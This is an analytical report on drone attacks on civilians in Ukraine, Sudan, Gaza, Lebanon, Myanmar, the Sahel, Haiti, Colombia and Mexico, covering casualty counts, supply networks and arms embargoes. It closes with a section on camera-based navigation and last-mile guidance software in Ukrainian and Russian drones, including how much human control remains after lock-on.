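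HRMMU verified that short-range drones killed at least 61 civilians and injured 282 in occupied territory up to April 2025. These were 11 per cent of all the civilian casualties it recorded from such drones. Most of the victims were in Donetsk region, especially the cities of Horlivka and Donetsk. HRMMU did not identify the attacker in each case, but the pilots were presumably Ukrainian.

Drone attacks on civilians in occupied territory resemble those in Kherson. In Horlivka in January 2024, a drone struck an intensive-care ambulance, killing a 58-year-old paramedic. On 8 December 2024, a munition from a drone injured four bus passengers in the city, all over 60, and a few hours later another drone attacked a second bus and injured a 72-year-old man. A week after that, a drone hit a car, killing a 66-year-old man and injuring a woman of the same age. HRMMU verified 32 deaths and 93 injuries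 in cars and buses in occupied territory, and at least six attacks on ambulances. In the cases it reviewed, the cars and buses showed no sign of military use.

The true number of drone casualties in occupied territory is probably higher. Of the people HRMMU verified as drone casualties there, 18 per cent had died, compared with 12 per cent in government-held areas. One likely reason is that deaths are reported more widely than injuries, so many injured people in occupied towns are not counted. HRMMU verified fewer casualties from all weapons in occupied territory in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but according to Frontliner, it warned that public information from these areas is growing scarcer and that the real toll could be significantly higher. The lower count may therefore reflect less information rather than fewer strikes.

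In October 2026, HRMMU verified 12 civilians killed and 18 injured by all weapons in occupied territory. Russian authorities publicly reported a total of at least 90 people killed and 306 injured there, and another 59 killed and 402 injured inside Russia. HRMMU could not check the vast majority of these claims, which may include non-civilians. If all 90 deaths were civilian, the toll in occupied territory would be equal to a quarter of the 360 deaths that HRMMU verified in government-held areas that month. For the first half of 2026, Russian authorities reported 250 civilians killed and 1,596 injured on Russian territory, 121 per cent more casualties than a year earlier, according to HRMMU's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

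The evidence indicates that Russian drones have attacked civilians on a larger scale than Ukrainian ones, and perhaps as a matter of policy. HRMMU found failures to protect civilians "particularly pronounced" in government-held areas, and it raised the possibility of a policy only in relation to Russian pilots. But investigators have hundreds of videos from Russian drones and almost none from Ukrainian ones, and they cannot visit Horlivka. They can say with confidence that pilots on the Ukrainian side hit civilian buses and ambulances, but not how often this happened or whether commanders knew.

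### Nets, detectors and evacuation

People near the front have adopted some of the defences that soldiers use. Local authorities have hung netting over streets and main roads in Kherson and other front-line areas to catch or detonate drones before they hit cars. Drivers and aid workers carry small detectors that sound an alarm when they pick up a drone's radio signals. Some ambulances and official vehicles carry jammers.

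Nets, detectors and jammers each protect only certain people in certain places. A net covers a stretch of road but not the garden or bus stop beside it, and crews have to hang and repair it within range of the drones. A detector may give a driver time to stop under trees. Neither detectors nor jammers work against fibre-optic drones. Many older people who stay in the riverside villages walk or cycle and have no vehicle that could carry a jammer.

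Nobody seems to have measured how many lives these measures save. A convincing study would compare casualties on roads with and without nets, adjusting for traffic and the number of drones overhead. A simple comparison could make nets look useless even if they work, because authorities tend to put them up where attacks are worst. Casualties from short-range drones rose through the first seven months of 2026 despite the defences, but so did the number of drones, and the toll might have been worse without the defences.

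The evidence that evacuation protects civilians is clearer. The authorities have ordered families with children to leave many front-line communities, and children made up less than 2 per cent of short-range drone casualties up to April 2025. The journey itself is dangerous because the road out runs through the area the drones can reach. On 6 October 2024 a drone struck two vehicles taking civilians out of the government-held part of Donetsk region, killing one volunteer and injuring another, although the first vehicle was clearly marked as an evacuation vehicle. In April 2025, near the village of Zoria in the same region, a drone hit a marked humanitarian vehicle escorting a car of elderly evacuees. After everyone had got out, a second drone dropped another munition, injuring an evacuee and a volunteer.

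The local ceasefire near Oleshky had the most visible effect. While it lasted, HRMMU documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region, although mines continued to kill and injure people. Officials and residents had been reporting since the winter of 2024–25 that drones were dropping mines on roads and in villages along the river, and those mines remain dangerous after the drones leave.

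## Drone attacks on civilians in Sudan and other conflicts, 2023 to 2026

Drones killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026. That is nearly three-quarters of the roughly 2,230 civilian deaths the UN human rights office confirmed there in those months, according to allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026), which reprints the office's press release. It is also almost three times as many civilians as short-range drones killed in Ukraine in all of 2025.

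The war began in April 2023 as a power struggle between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that now holds most of the west of the country. eNCA's *Drones behind nearly 75% of civilian deaths this year in Sudan war* (2026) reported that both sides rely on drones that can hit targets hundreds of kilometres away. So many of the drones that killed people in Sudan were much larger than the quadcopters over Kherson.

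### What the Sudan figures count

The UN office documented at least 1,390 civilian deaths in the first half of 2026. Dabanga's *Int’l pressure had temporary positive effect in North Kordofan* (2026) reports that drones caused at least 1,120 of them, or about 81 per cent. From July to October drones caused just under 520 of 840 deaths, or 62 per cent. allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026) reports at least 306 deaths in the first three weeks of October alone. If all of them were civilians, drones killed only about 210 in the rest of those four months.

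The UN office thinks the real toll is probably higher, because it counts only deaths it has confirmed. But its figure for the share caused by drones may be too high, because a strike on a market leaves many witnesses and often a video, whereas the killing of a family on the road out of a captured town may leave nobody to report it.

Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED) is a monitoring group that compiles reports of political violence. Its *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026) reports 515 drone strikes and at least 2,670 deaths in 2025, with combatants and civilians counted together. Strikes rose by 81 per cent from 2024 and deaths by nearly 600 per cent, so the average strike killed about five people in 2025, up from one or two the year before. Heavier munitions, more crowded targets or better reporting of the deadliest strikes could explain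 the rise in deaths per strike.

ACLED and the UN Human Rights Office have different death tolls for January and February 2026. Sky News' *Sudan shows how the nature of war is changing* (2026) reports that ACLED recorded 198 strikes in those months, of which at least 52 harmed civilians and killed 478 people. The UN Human Rights Office (2026) had information on just over 500 civilians killed by drones up to 15 March. More than 200 of them died in March, which leaves about 300 for January and February. Some of ACLED's 478 may have been fighters, and ACLED does not wait for the kind of confirmation that the UN office requires.

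### Large drones and small ones

The army's air wing relies on the Iranian Mohajer-6, according to an inventory by the Sudan Tribune. It can fly for 12 hours and carry up to four guided munitions. The army also flies two Turkish models, the Bayraktar TB2 and the much heavier Akinci. The RSF has Chinese-made strike drones, which observers have seen operating from Nyala airport in South Darfur. The Sudan Tribune reports that the RSF also launches one-way drones from Nyala with a range of about 2,000 km, enough to reach anywhere in Sudan.

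Small drones are also in use. The inventory lists FPV drones and DJI drones that the RSF has adapted to drop 120 mm mortar shells. These shells weigh more than 10 kg, far more than a photographer's quadcopter can lift, so the drones that carry them must be larger multirotors.

The UN office's announcement does not divide the 1,630 deaths by type of drone, so the number caused by small drones is unknown. The evidence about particular strikes points mostly to larger weapons. Investigators from the UN Fact-Finding Mission for Sudan, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2023, found parts consistent with the Akinci in wreckage from strikes attributed to the army in Darfur and Kordofan, according to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026). They linked other strikes to the Yiha III, a loitering munition, which circles over an area before it dives. The mission's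 chair, Mohamed Chande Othman, told the Human Rights Council that long-range drones in particular had "redefined the battlefields" (UNOG Newsroom, *HRC63*, 2026). Small drones probably caused a larger share of the deaths around besieged towns such as Dilling and Kadugli, where the opposing forces were close together.

### Markets, hospitals and power stations

At least 39 of the drone strikes that the UN office documented in the first half of 2026 hit markets, and 16 hit hospitals or other health facilities. Another 20 hit civilian vehicles, and 17 hit fuel depots or tankers. More than two-thirds of the civilian casualties were in the Kordofan region, the main battleground between army territory in the centre and RSF territory in the west. A UN official told the Security Council that, between January and April 2026, drones had caused almost four in five of the reported deaths and injuries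 among children, according to a United Nations (2026) meeting record.

Three strikes or series of strikes have particularly good documentation.

On 4 December 2025, RSF drones hit a kindergarten in Kalogi, South Kordofan, during a school ceremony, then struck people who came to help. The mission counted 114 dead, about 60 of them children. The chair and the Sudan Tribune say the last target was a hospital, while the Darfur Network for Human Rights, in a summary published on allAfrica as *Drone Warfare and External Networks Are Fueling Sudan's War Crimes* (2026), says it was a vehicle taking casualties there. The difference matters for intent, because a drone can fly to a hospital on stored coordinates, but someone normally has to be watching for it to follow a moving vehicle. On either account, the drones hit rescuers soon after the first explosion, which is hard to explain by one wrong set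 of coordinates.

On 20 March 2026, the first day of Eid al-Fitr, the army struck the teaching hospital in Ed Daein, East Darfur, twice. The strikes hit the emergency ward and the blood bank, killing at least 70 people and wounding 146. The hospital stopped functioning, and the mission said that more than two million people lost access to critical care.

In a smaller attack, on Yabus in Blue Nile state, an army drone hit the main market and nearby water infrastructure and killed at least 13 civilians. The mission verified that the army had used the Yiha III, which makes the attack useful evidence connecting a specific weapon to its victims.

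The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both sides had committed serious violations of the law of armed conflict, some amounting to war crimes. Both sides have denied abuses in the past (Le Poidevin, *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes*, 2026). Sudan's government also objects to being treated as the RSF's equal and blames the RSF's foreign backers for prolonging the war (allAfrica, *UN Human Rights Council Urged to Widen Sudan Arms Embargo*, 2026).

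The Reckoning Project (2026), a group that collects testimony for war-crimes cases, interviewed 31 people who had seen air or drone strikes in Darfur. It documented 17 strikes on markets, hospitals, weddings and shelters between October 2024 and April 2026, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan’s warring parties deliberately target civilians in Darfur airstrikes, report says* (2026). The total includes strikes by both drones and crewed aircraft, which witnesses may be unable to tell apart.

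Since the summer, RSF drones have increasingly hit the services towns depend on. Between May and July they repeatedly damaged electricity and fuel sites in El Obeid, an army-held city partly under siege, and a maternity hospital there had to suspend operations after a nearby strike. Between 20 October and 4 November the UN office attributed 29 strikes on power facilities and fuel stations in 11 states to the RSF. allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026) describes how such waves of strikes stop dialysis and surgery, spoil vaccines, leave bakeries without fuel, and lead people to drink unsafe water, which spreads cholera.

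The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said in a June 2026 speech that long-range drones had also destroyed aid convoys, as reported in Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. It is less certain that a drone carried out one of the best-known convoy attacks, which killed five members of a UN convoy in North Darfur in June 2025. GZERO Media's *In Sudan the skies have turned deadly* calls it an "aerial strike" without saying that the aircraft was a drone.

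### How the drones reach Sudan

In its account of the supply routes, published on 3 September 2026, the Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a network of people and companies in the United Arab Emirates, Chad, south-eastern Libya and Puntland, a semi-autonomous part of Somalia, had supplied the RSF with weapons, drones and personnel. Cargo planes used airfields in Libya and the Somali port city of Bosaso. Nyala airport was the main entry point to Sudan.

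The network also supplied drone crews. The mission estimated that between 350 and 2,000 Colombian military contractors had worked for the RSF, operating and maintaining drones and training its fighters. Witnesses said some had first spent two months at a military-style facility in the Emirates. On 28 April 2026 a Security Council committee sanctioned a retired Colombian colonel, Álvaro Andrés Quijano Becerra, and his wife for running the recruitment.

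The states that the mission named gave very different answers:

- The United Arab Emirates rejected all the allegations and called them a "false media campaign". The mission concluded that individuals and entities linked to the country had played a significant role.
- Chad denied any part in transfers and affirmed its neutrality, although the mission found that private networks had used its remote border areas.
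- Somalia did not give the mission a substantive reply. Its government later said that it did not let the warring parties use its territory, but acknowledged "gaps" in how it shares information with its regions.
- Colombia acknowledged that its nationals were involved and described new measures against mercenaries. The mission found no evidence that the Colombian state was responsible.

Part of the evidence against the Emirates is that howitzers and air-defence systems found in RSF areas were of types that China had previously exported to the Emirates. That traces such equipment to the Emirates but does not show who decided to send it on. Cargo records and testimony from people who worked in the network would be better evidence of that.

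Much less is known about the army's suppliers. The mission said that part of its investigation was at an early stage. ACLED names Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey as sources of the army's drone technology. Turkey is a member of the MTCR, and the Akinci is big enough to fall in Category I, the regime's most restricted class.

### An embargo on one region

The UN arms embargo covers only Darfur, in western Sudan. The Security Council's sanctions there date from 2005, long before either side had armed drones, and the Council did not redesign them when the fighting spread to the whole country in 2023.

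The arms embargo covers only Darfur, so it affects the two sides unequally. Weapons that land in Nyala for the RSF breach it because the city is in Darfur, but drones that the army imports through Port Sudan, on the other side of the country, do not breach it on arrival. Amnesty International found that the United Arab Emirates had re-exported advanced Chinese weapons that turned up in both Darfur and Khartoum. It called their use in Darfur a clear breach, but weapons that stayed in the capital would have been outside the embargo.

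In 2026 the United States proposed extending the embargo to all of Sudan and restricting supplies of drones and dual-use technology. Sudan, Russia and China opposed a wider embargo, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026). The UN Security Council had renewed the existing measures for a year in 2025, but in September 2026 it renewed them for only a month while members negotiated. The United States then withdrew its proposal for lack of support, as Boechat (2026) reported in *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December*. On 8 October the Council extended the Darfur embargo until 11 December.

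A nationwide embargo would fall hardest on the army, which is presumably one reason Sudan's government rejects it. The government can argue that a recognised state is entitled to buy arms to put down a rebellion. The mission would reply that the state has used such arms on a teaching hospital. Extending the embargo would also not solve the larger problem of enforcement. Suppliers have already broken it in the one region it covers, and although the Council can put people on a sanctions list, it has no inspectors at Nyala.

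### Gaza and Lebanon

McAvoy and colleagues report that more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups now have drones. In June 2026, Türk spoke of a "new circle of hell" and named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Israel, Lebanon and Myanmar, but he gave no numbers for any of them. The evidence on these wars, and on drone violence in Latin America and the Caribbean, mostly covers single incidents or short periods.

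In Gaza, Israel flies small quadcopters at street level as well as large armed drones. In July 2025 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with seven soldiers and officers who had served there. They described using camera quadcopters made by the Chinese company Autel, which cost about $3,000, to drop hand grenades on Palestinians, including children, to drive people out of an area or stop them returning to it. One soldier, whose battalion spent nearly 100 days near Rafah, said its drones killed about one person a day, almost all of them unarmed. The battalion's reports listed everyone its drones killed as a terrorist.

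Soldiers can describe their unit's orders and what the pilot saw on the screen, which victims cannot know. But the witnesses were anonymous, and the rate in one battalion's sector cannot be extrapolated to all of Gaza. Other testimony concerns quadcopters that carry guns. Nizam Mamode, a British surgeon who worked at Nasser Hospital in August and September 2024, told a parliamentary committee in London that drones had shot civilians, including children, after bombings. A surgeon can identify the projectile but has to rely on patients to learn where it came from. Israel denies that its forces target civilians. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths by the October 2025 ceasefire, but it does not separate them by weapon or distinguish civilians from fighters.

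In Lebanon the typical weapon is a large drone that fires a guided missile at a car or motorcycle. Israel continued these strikes after its November 2024 ceasefire with the armed movement Hezbollah, saying it was attacking Hezbollah members. A strike in Bint Jbeil on 21 September 2025 killed five people, including three children. The Israeli army said its target was a Hezbollah member and acknowledged that civilians had died. By late November 2025 the UN human rights office had verified at least 127 civilian deaths from Israeli operations since the ceasefire. That total includes deaths from other air strikes and gunfire, and does not cover the fighting of 2026.

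Civilians in Israel face long-range drones from several directions. In July 2024, a drone launched by Yemen's Houthi movement killed a man in Tel Aviv.

### Myanmar, Congo and the Sahel

Opposition fighters in Myanmar began using small armed drones soon after the military coup of 2021 because they had no aircraft, and the military later bought large numbers of drones too. The deadliest reported drone attack on civilians there came on 5 August 2024, when drones bombed Rohingya families waiting near the town of Maungdaw to cross the river into Bangladesh. Witnesses interviewed by Reuters described many dozens of dead, and one reported seeing more than 200 bodies. Several blamed the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group fighting the military for the town. The group denied responsibility and blamed the military. Investigators could not reach the riverbank, so neither the death toll nor the attacker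 has been established.

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the army flies Chinese-made CH-4 drones, which have a similar role to the American Reaper but are smaller, and the M23 rebels have fibre-optic FPV drones. In February 2024 the army accused Rwanda, which backs M23, of a drone attack on Goma airport that damaged civilian aircraft. An accusation by one party to the war is weak evidence of who launched a drone, particularly when both sides operate several kinds. Türk and Jan Egeland of the Norwegian Refugee Council name Congo among the places where drones endanger everyday life, but neither gives a death toll.

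States have done most of the documented killing by drone in the Sahel. Human Rights Watch investigated three strikes by Burkina Faso's military between August and November 2023, which killed at least 60 civilians at a funeral and two crowded markets, one of them in Mali. The government said it had struck Islamist fighters. Its drones were Turkish TB2s, whose cameras would have shown a crowd. In Mali, Amnesty International found that army drone strikes on 17 March 2024 killed at least 13 civilians, including seven children, in the northern village of Amasrakad. The jihadist group JNIM now also flies armed drones, but it is much less clear how many civilians they have killed.

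Drone Wars UK, a British monitoring organisation, counted at least 943 civilians killed in at least 50 drone strikes in six African countries between November 2021 and November 2024. More than half died in Ethiopia. The group relied largely on published reports, so its total omits strikes in places that journalists cannot reach. The UN's figure for Sudan alone over ten months of 2026 is far higher.

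### Police drones in Haiti

Haiti is unusual because the drones belong mainly to the authorities. Gangs control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and in March 2025 a task force under the prime minister's office began attacking them with small drones carrying explosives. Contractors from Vectus Global, the company of the American security entrepreneur Erik Prince, have supported these operations.

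Human Rights Watch reported in March 2026 that the drones had killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. At least 60 of the dead were apparently bystanders: 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members, and 17 children. That would be about 5 per cent of the total, a low share for explosives used in a crowded city. But this figure depends on who classified the other 1,183 as gang members. If officials or neighbours assumed that any adult man killed in a gang's territory was a member, the true share is higher. HRMMU suspected that pilots in Ukraine were making a similar assumption about men.

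On 20 September 2025 drones struck Simon Pelé, a district of Cité Soleil, where a gang leader was reportedly preparing to hand out gifts to children for his birthday. A Haitian human rights group said the explosions killed at least eight children. Police are normally bound by human rights law, which allows them to kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. A man handing out gifts does not pose such a threat, even though he may well have been a dangerous criminal. The UN human rights office said in October 2025 that most of the strikes were probably unlawful for this reason. Haiti's government could answer that the gangs are organised enough for the fighting to count as an armed conflict. If so, it could attack gang fighters more freely, though it would still have to weigh the risk to the children around them.

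Haitian gangs have also reportedly obtained drones. They are not responsible for the 1,243 deaths.

### Colombia and Mexico

In Colombia, armed groups carry out most drone attacks, dropping grenades or mortar shells from commercial quadcopters, usually on soldiers and police. On 23 July 2024 an explosive from a drone killed a 10-year-old boy on a football pitch in El Plateado, in the south-west. The army blamed a dissident faction of the former FARC guerrillas. Colombia's military counted about 115 drone attacks by armed groups in 2024, but it compiles these figures mainly to track attacks on its own forces.

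Mexican officials likewise count attacks more reliably than victims. The defence ministry recorded five drone attacks by criminal groups in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first seven and a half months of 2023. Cartels have used quadcopters against each other, against the army and against villages they want to empty or control. After gunmen and drones attacked a village in Heliodoro Castillo, in the state of Guerrero, in January 2024, a priest who runs a local human rights centre said that about 30 people might have died, while prosecutors initially confirmed five deaths. Neither figure separates out the deaths caused by drones.

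### Comparing the counts

No row below gives a national total for small drones alone. An asterisk marks a figure that cannot be compared with the UN's count for Sudan, and the last column gives the reason.

| Conflict | Period | Civilian deaths | Drones | Source | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | January–October 2026 | More than 1,630 | All types | UN human rights office | Baseline |
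| Sudan* | 2025 | At least 2,670 | All types | ACLED | Includes combatants |
| Six African countries | November 2021–November 2024 | At least 943 | All types, mostly large | Drone Wars UK | Roughly comparable, with looser verification |
| Gaza* | Nearly 100 days, 2025 | About one a day | Grenade-dropping quadcopters | +972 and Local Call | One battalion, one soldier's estimate |
| Lebanon* | November 2024–November 2025 | At least 127 | Mostly large | UN human rights office | All weapons |
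| Myanmar* | 5 August 2024 | Dozens to more than 200 | Small armed drones | Witnesses interviewed by Reuters | One attack |
| DR Congo* | 2026 | No total given | Large and FPV | Türk's speech | No number |
| Burkina Faso* | August–November 2023 | At least 60 | Large (TB2) | Human Rights Watch | Three strikes |
| Haiti* | March 2025–January 2026 | At least 60 of 1,243 killed | Small, explosive | Human Rights Watch | Disputable who was a civilian |
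| Colombia* | 23 July 2024 | 1 | Commercial quadcopter | Colombian army | One attack |
| Mexico* | January 2024 | 5 to about 30 | Quadcopters, with gunmen | Prosecutors and a local priest | Drones and guns together |

The countries can't be ranked by this table, because a low number may mean either few deaths or few investigators. The attacks on El Plateado and Maungdaw are included because survivors described them. The table does show that national armies use armed drones around civilians in Sudan, Gaza, Lebanon and the Sahel, as do armed groups in Sudan, Myanmar, Colombia and Mexico, and police with private contractors in Haiti. Well-equipped forces use cheap drones too. The Israeli army, which has some of the most advanced aircraft in the world, also used $3,000 quadcopters with grenades.

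The strongest evidence of deliberate attacks on civilians comes from the strikes on rescuers in Kalogi and the soldiers' accounts from Gaza. In Burkina Faso, Bint Jbeil and Cité Soleil, the authorities named a fighter or a gang member as the target, and they are accused of failing to check who else was present or of accepting too many deaths. Such strikes can be just as unlawful and deadly, but they call for different remedies. Better verification before a strike might have saved the children in Cité Soleil, whereas it would not stop a crew that knows it is attacking a kindergarten.

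### Where artificial intelligence comes in

Gaza is the only one of these conflicts where public evidence ties artificial intelligence to the choice of targets, and that evidence concerns lists of people, not drones. In April 2024, +972 and Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, with little human checking of each name. The Israeli military said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Soldiers who described the grenade-dropping quadcopters said troops flew them by hand.

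McAvoy and colleagues warn in general terms that targeting software produces targets faster than people can validate them. Egeland's foreword to their study mentions a drone that "apparently selected a target" by itself, but does not link it to a particular country, so it is not a finding about Sudan or Gaza. The mission's evidence on Sudan is of Colombian crews operating the RSF's drones. Nobody may be watching when the RSF's long-range one-way drones arrive, but flying to stored coordinates is a much older technology than autonomous target selection, and a person still chose the power station as the target.

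## Software takes over the final approach, 2023 to 2025

Near the front in Ukraine, jamming cuts drones off from the satellite signals they navigate by and from their pilots' radio control. From 2023, engineers on both sides began fielding visual navigation software to replace the satellite signals and last-mile guidance to replace the pilot during the final part of an attack. Last-mile guidance therefore affects whether anyone can still stop the attack.

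### Finding the way by camera

A drone with visual navigation films the ground and carries a small computer that stores satellite images or terrain maps of the route. Software finds the place on the map that best matches the camera picture, and the autopilot uses that position to correct the course. The drone sends and receives no signal that could be jammed. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this method in the 1980s, as the Ukrainian research group Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026) points out. Cheap cameras and processors have since made it affordable for much simpler aircraft.

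A related method, visual odometry, works without a map. Software measures how features on the ground shift from one frame to the next and adds up the movement, so small errors also add up over a long flight. Drones from the American company Skydio could at first do this only below 30 metres, because the software had too few usable ground features to track from higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar published in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers.

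Long-range drones need visual navigation most. Ukrainian ones have to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide and often follow a route of more than 1,000 points. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that by summer 2025 several Ukrainian units were flying drones with a one-pound navigation box from the American company Vermeer. In October 2026 the radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov warned that Geran drones, the Russian-built version of the Shahed, were also navigating visually, using stored Google map images (Murdoch, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, 2026).

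Camera-based navigation should prevent some accidents in which a drone loses its satellite signal and crashes into a block of flats that nobody targeted. But it also makes jamming less likely to protect a power station the crew is attacking. The camera has to see the ground, so fog, low cloud and darkness limit the method.

### One attack, from target to impact

Last-mile guidance usually comes as a module, made up of a camera and a chip, that soldiers or manufacturers add to an ordinary FPV drone. Bondar saw the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrate its version. After the pilot marked an object, one program tracked it from frame to frame while another flew the drone towards it. A neural network kept redrawing the object's outline as it moved.

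The New York Times followed a strike of this kind in 2025 at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses there, and jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

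1. Lipa pointed the camera at one side of a building. The navigator, Bober, compared the image with a digital map and agreed that it was the right one.
2. Lipa flipped a switch, and the software took over the steering.
3. During the descent the link to the crew failed. The drone kept adjusting its heading and speed.
4. It hit an outside wall and exploded. A second drone filmed the explosion, but it was unclear whether anyone had been hurt.

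The two men decided which building to attack and when. They could not see who was inside, so they judged it to be a military target from what the surveillance drone had shown earlier. Once the link failed, they could not have stopped the attack.

Pilots can sometimes still control a drone after lock-on. In a test by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, a pilot spent half an hour repeatedly locking an unarmed drone onto a moving car, taking his hands off the controls, and pulling the drone away just before impact. His radio link held throughout. Bondar describes another widely used system, VGI-9, that allows only small corrections even when the pilot still has a link. Pilots use these modules mainly where they expect to lose the link, so in many real attacks they can abort only briefly after lock-on.

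The drone then flies alone for longer if the pilot locked on from farther away. NORDA's early modules worked from 400 metres and its fifth version, in summer 2025, from 2,000 metres. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* gave a typical final stretch of 100 to 1,000 metres in March 2025. Another company, ZIR, says its software can fly a drone for up to 3 km. The table assumes 113 km/h, about the fastest speed The New York Times gives for small multicopters, so slower drones would take longer.

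| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | A person walks | A car at 50 km/h travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 13 seconds | 18 m | 180 m |
| 1,000 m | 32 seconds | 44 m | 440 m |
| 2,000 m | 64 seconds | 89 m | 890 m |
| 3,000 m | 96 seconds | 133 m | 1,330 m |

These are the longest periods without control at that speed, since the link may hold for part of the dive.

### How often guided drones hit

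Most published claims about performance go back to Bondar's 2025 study. Its interviewees, from several military organisations and companies, agreed that guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The figures come from interviews rather than flight records, and some interviewees sell the guidance modules.

The gain for a good crew is probably smaller. The same study reports that highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance, and Jajcay's team managed 43 per cent. Even if software had saved every flight the team lost to enemy jamming, the rate would have reached only 74 per cent. A "hit" in Bondar's study can also mean the drone struck a tank or trench but missed the weak point the pilot was aiming for.

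The makers' figures are similar or better. According to a Bumblebee sales pamphlet, more than 70 per cent of guided attacks are direct hits, and ZIR claims a precision of about 90 cm. In the brigade that attacked Borysivka, one soldier who had tested 15 guided drones thought the Bumblebee was the best, but an officer responsible for new technology said such weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than those flown by skilled pilots.

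The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side was using these drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw". It had trouble with moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Trench Art later argued, by contrast, that guidance software had largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. Front-line units apparently didn't all agree, since Ukraine's National Guard kept switching to fibre-optic drones.

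Trial results and front-line reports differ widely for the HX-2, a drone made by the German company Helsing. A German defence ministry presentation from November 2025 said that only 25 per cent of the drones had launched in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment, according to Kyiv Post. The German newspaper Die Welt reported 35 per cent accuracy, according to Militarnyi's *German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. Helsing replied that the drone had scored close to 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and that the Ukrainian unit that tested it had asked for more than 1,000 more. The company also denied a high failure rate on take-off, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). The presentation said that the drones lacked components needed for terminal guidance. If so, their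 poor results are weak evidence of how well guidance works.

The Lancet, a loitering munition, was the first Russian drone to carry such software, in mid to late 2023. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) quotes an operator as saying that in the final approach the software "takes over and does the job". Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a sea drone thought a person had steered it to the end. Video of the last few seconds of an attack on civilians may likewise not show investigators whether a person or software was in control.

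### How many drones, and at what price

Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with artificial-intelligence functions in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it contracted. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Published deliveries are far below that share. By the end of 2025 NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules, and another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, had supplied more than 30,000 weapons with guidance software, some of them long-range drones. Together these equal less than 3 per cent of the nearly 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine made that year. Other companies also supplied modules, but nobody has published a total.

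The Odessa Journal reported that Helsing had delivered 1,950 of an earlier model, the HF-1, and had another 2,050 to deliver when a company representative spoke to reporters. About 40 per cent of the shipments were still in Ukraine's inventory, according to the German presentation.

Russia seems to have chosen a simpler approach. In September 2025 its forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. Bondar reports that a Molniya originally cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet, and that all mass-produced versions come with basic guidance. The launch figures don't show how often crews used this guidance.

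In March 2025 The Fourth Law's module cost $50 to $100. Adding $100 to a $500 drone pays for itself if the hit rate rises by a fifth, say from 43 to 52 per cent. Bondar found that soldiers could learn to use the guidance functions in 30 minutes to a day. By July 2026 a Ukrainian FPV drone costing about $500 had built-in guidance and had reportedly hit a target 110 km away, according to *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026).

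### When the software follows the wrong thing

Tracking fails when something comes between the camera and the target, such as a tree, smoke or another vehicle. In *Borrowed Eyes* (2026), a civil study, a camera on a walking robot tracked a tiny drone and sent it position updates. People walking between the two blocked the view 36 times for longer than half a second, and the system found the drone again every time. The longest gap was 2.78 seconds, in which an attack drone at 113 km/h would cover about 87 metres. A safety switch was set to hand control to a second tracking system after four seconds without a visual estimate. An attack drone that has lost its link has no pilot to take over, so where it comes down depends on how its maker programmed it to respond. A drone that has lost sight of its target could hit someone standing beyond it.

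The software's lock can also jump to another object. In January 2024, footage showed a Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In *Borrowed Eyes*, the system once mistook the rail of a stepladder for the drone and pulled the drone 0.68 metres off course. Bondar says the Molniya's software follows a moving object that contrasts with its background, and cannot tell an army truck from a bus. If a family car overtook the truck at the wrong moment, the lock could pass to the car. NORDA's test avoided this problem because its car was alone on the road, in daylight.

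Software that recognises types of object might prevent some of these jumps, but its categories are crude. Bondar lists infantry, tanks, minivans and "civilian automobiles" among the target types that ZIR's software can identify. The software could use the last category either to avoid civilian cars or to attack them, and soldiers on both sides drive such cars.

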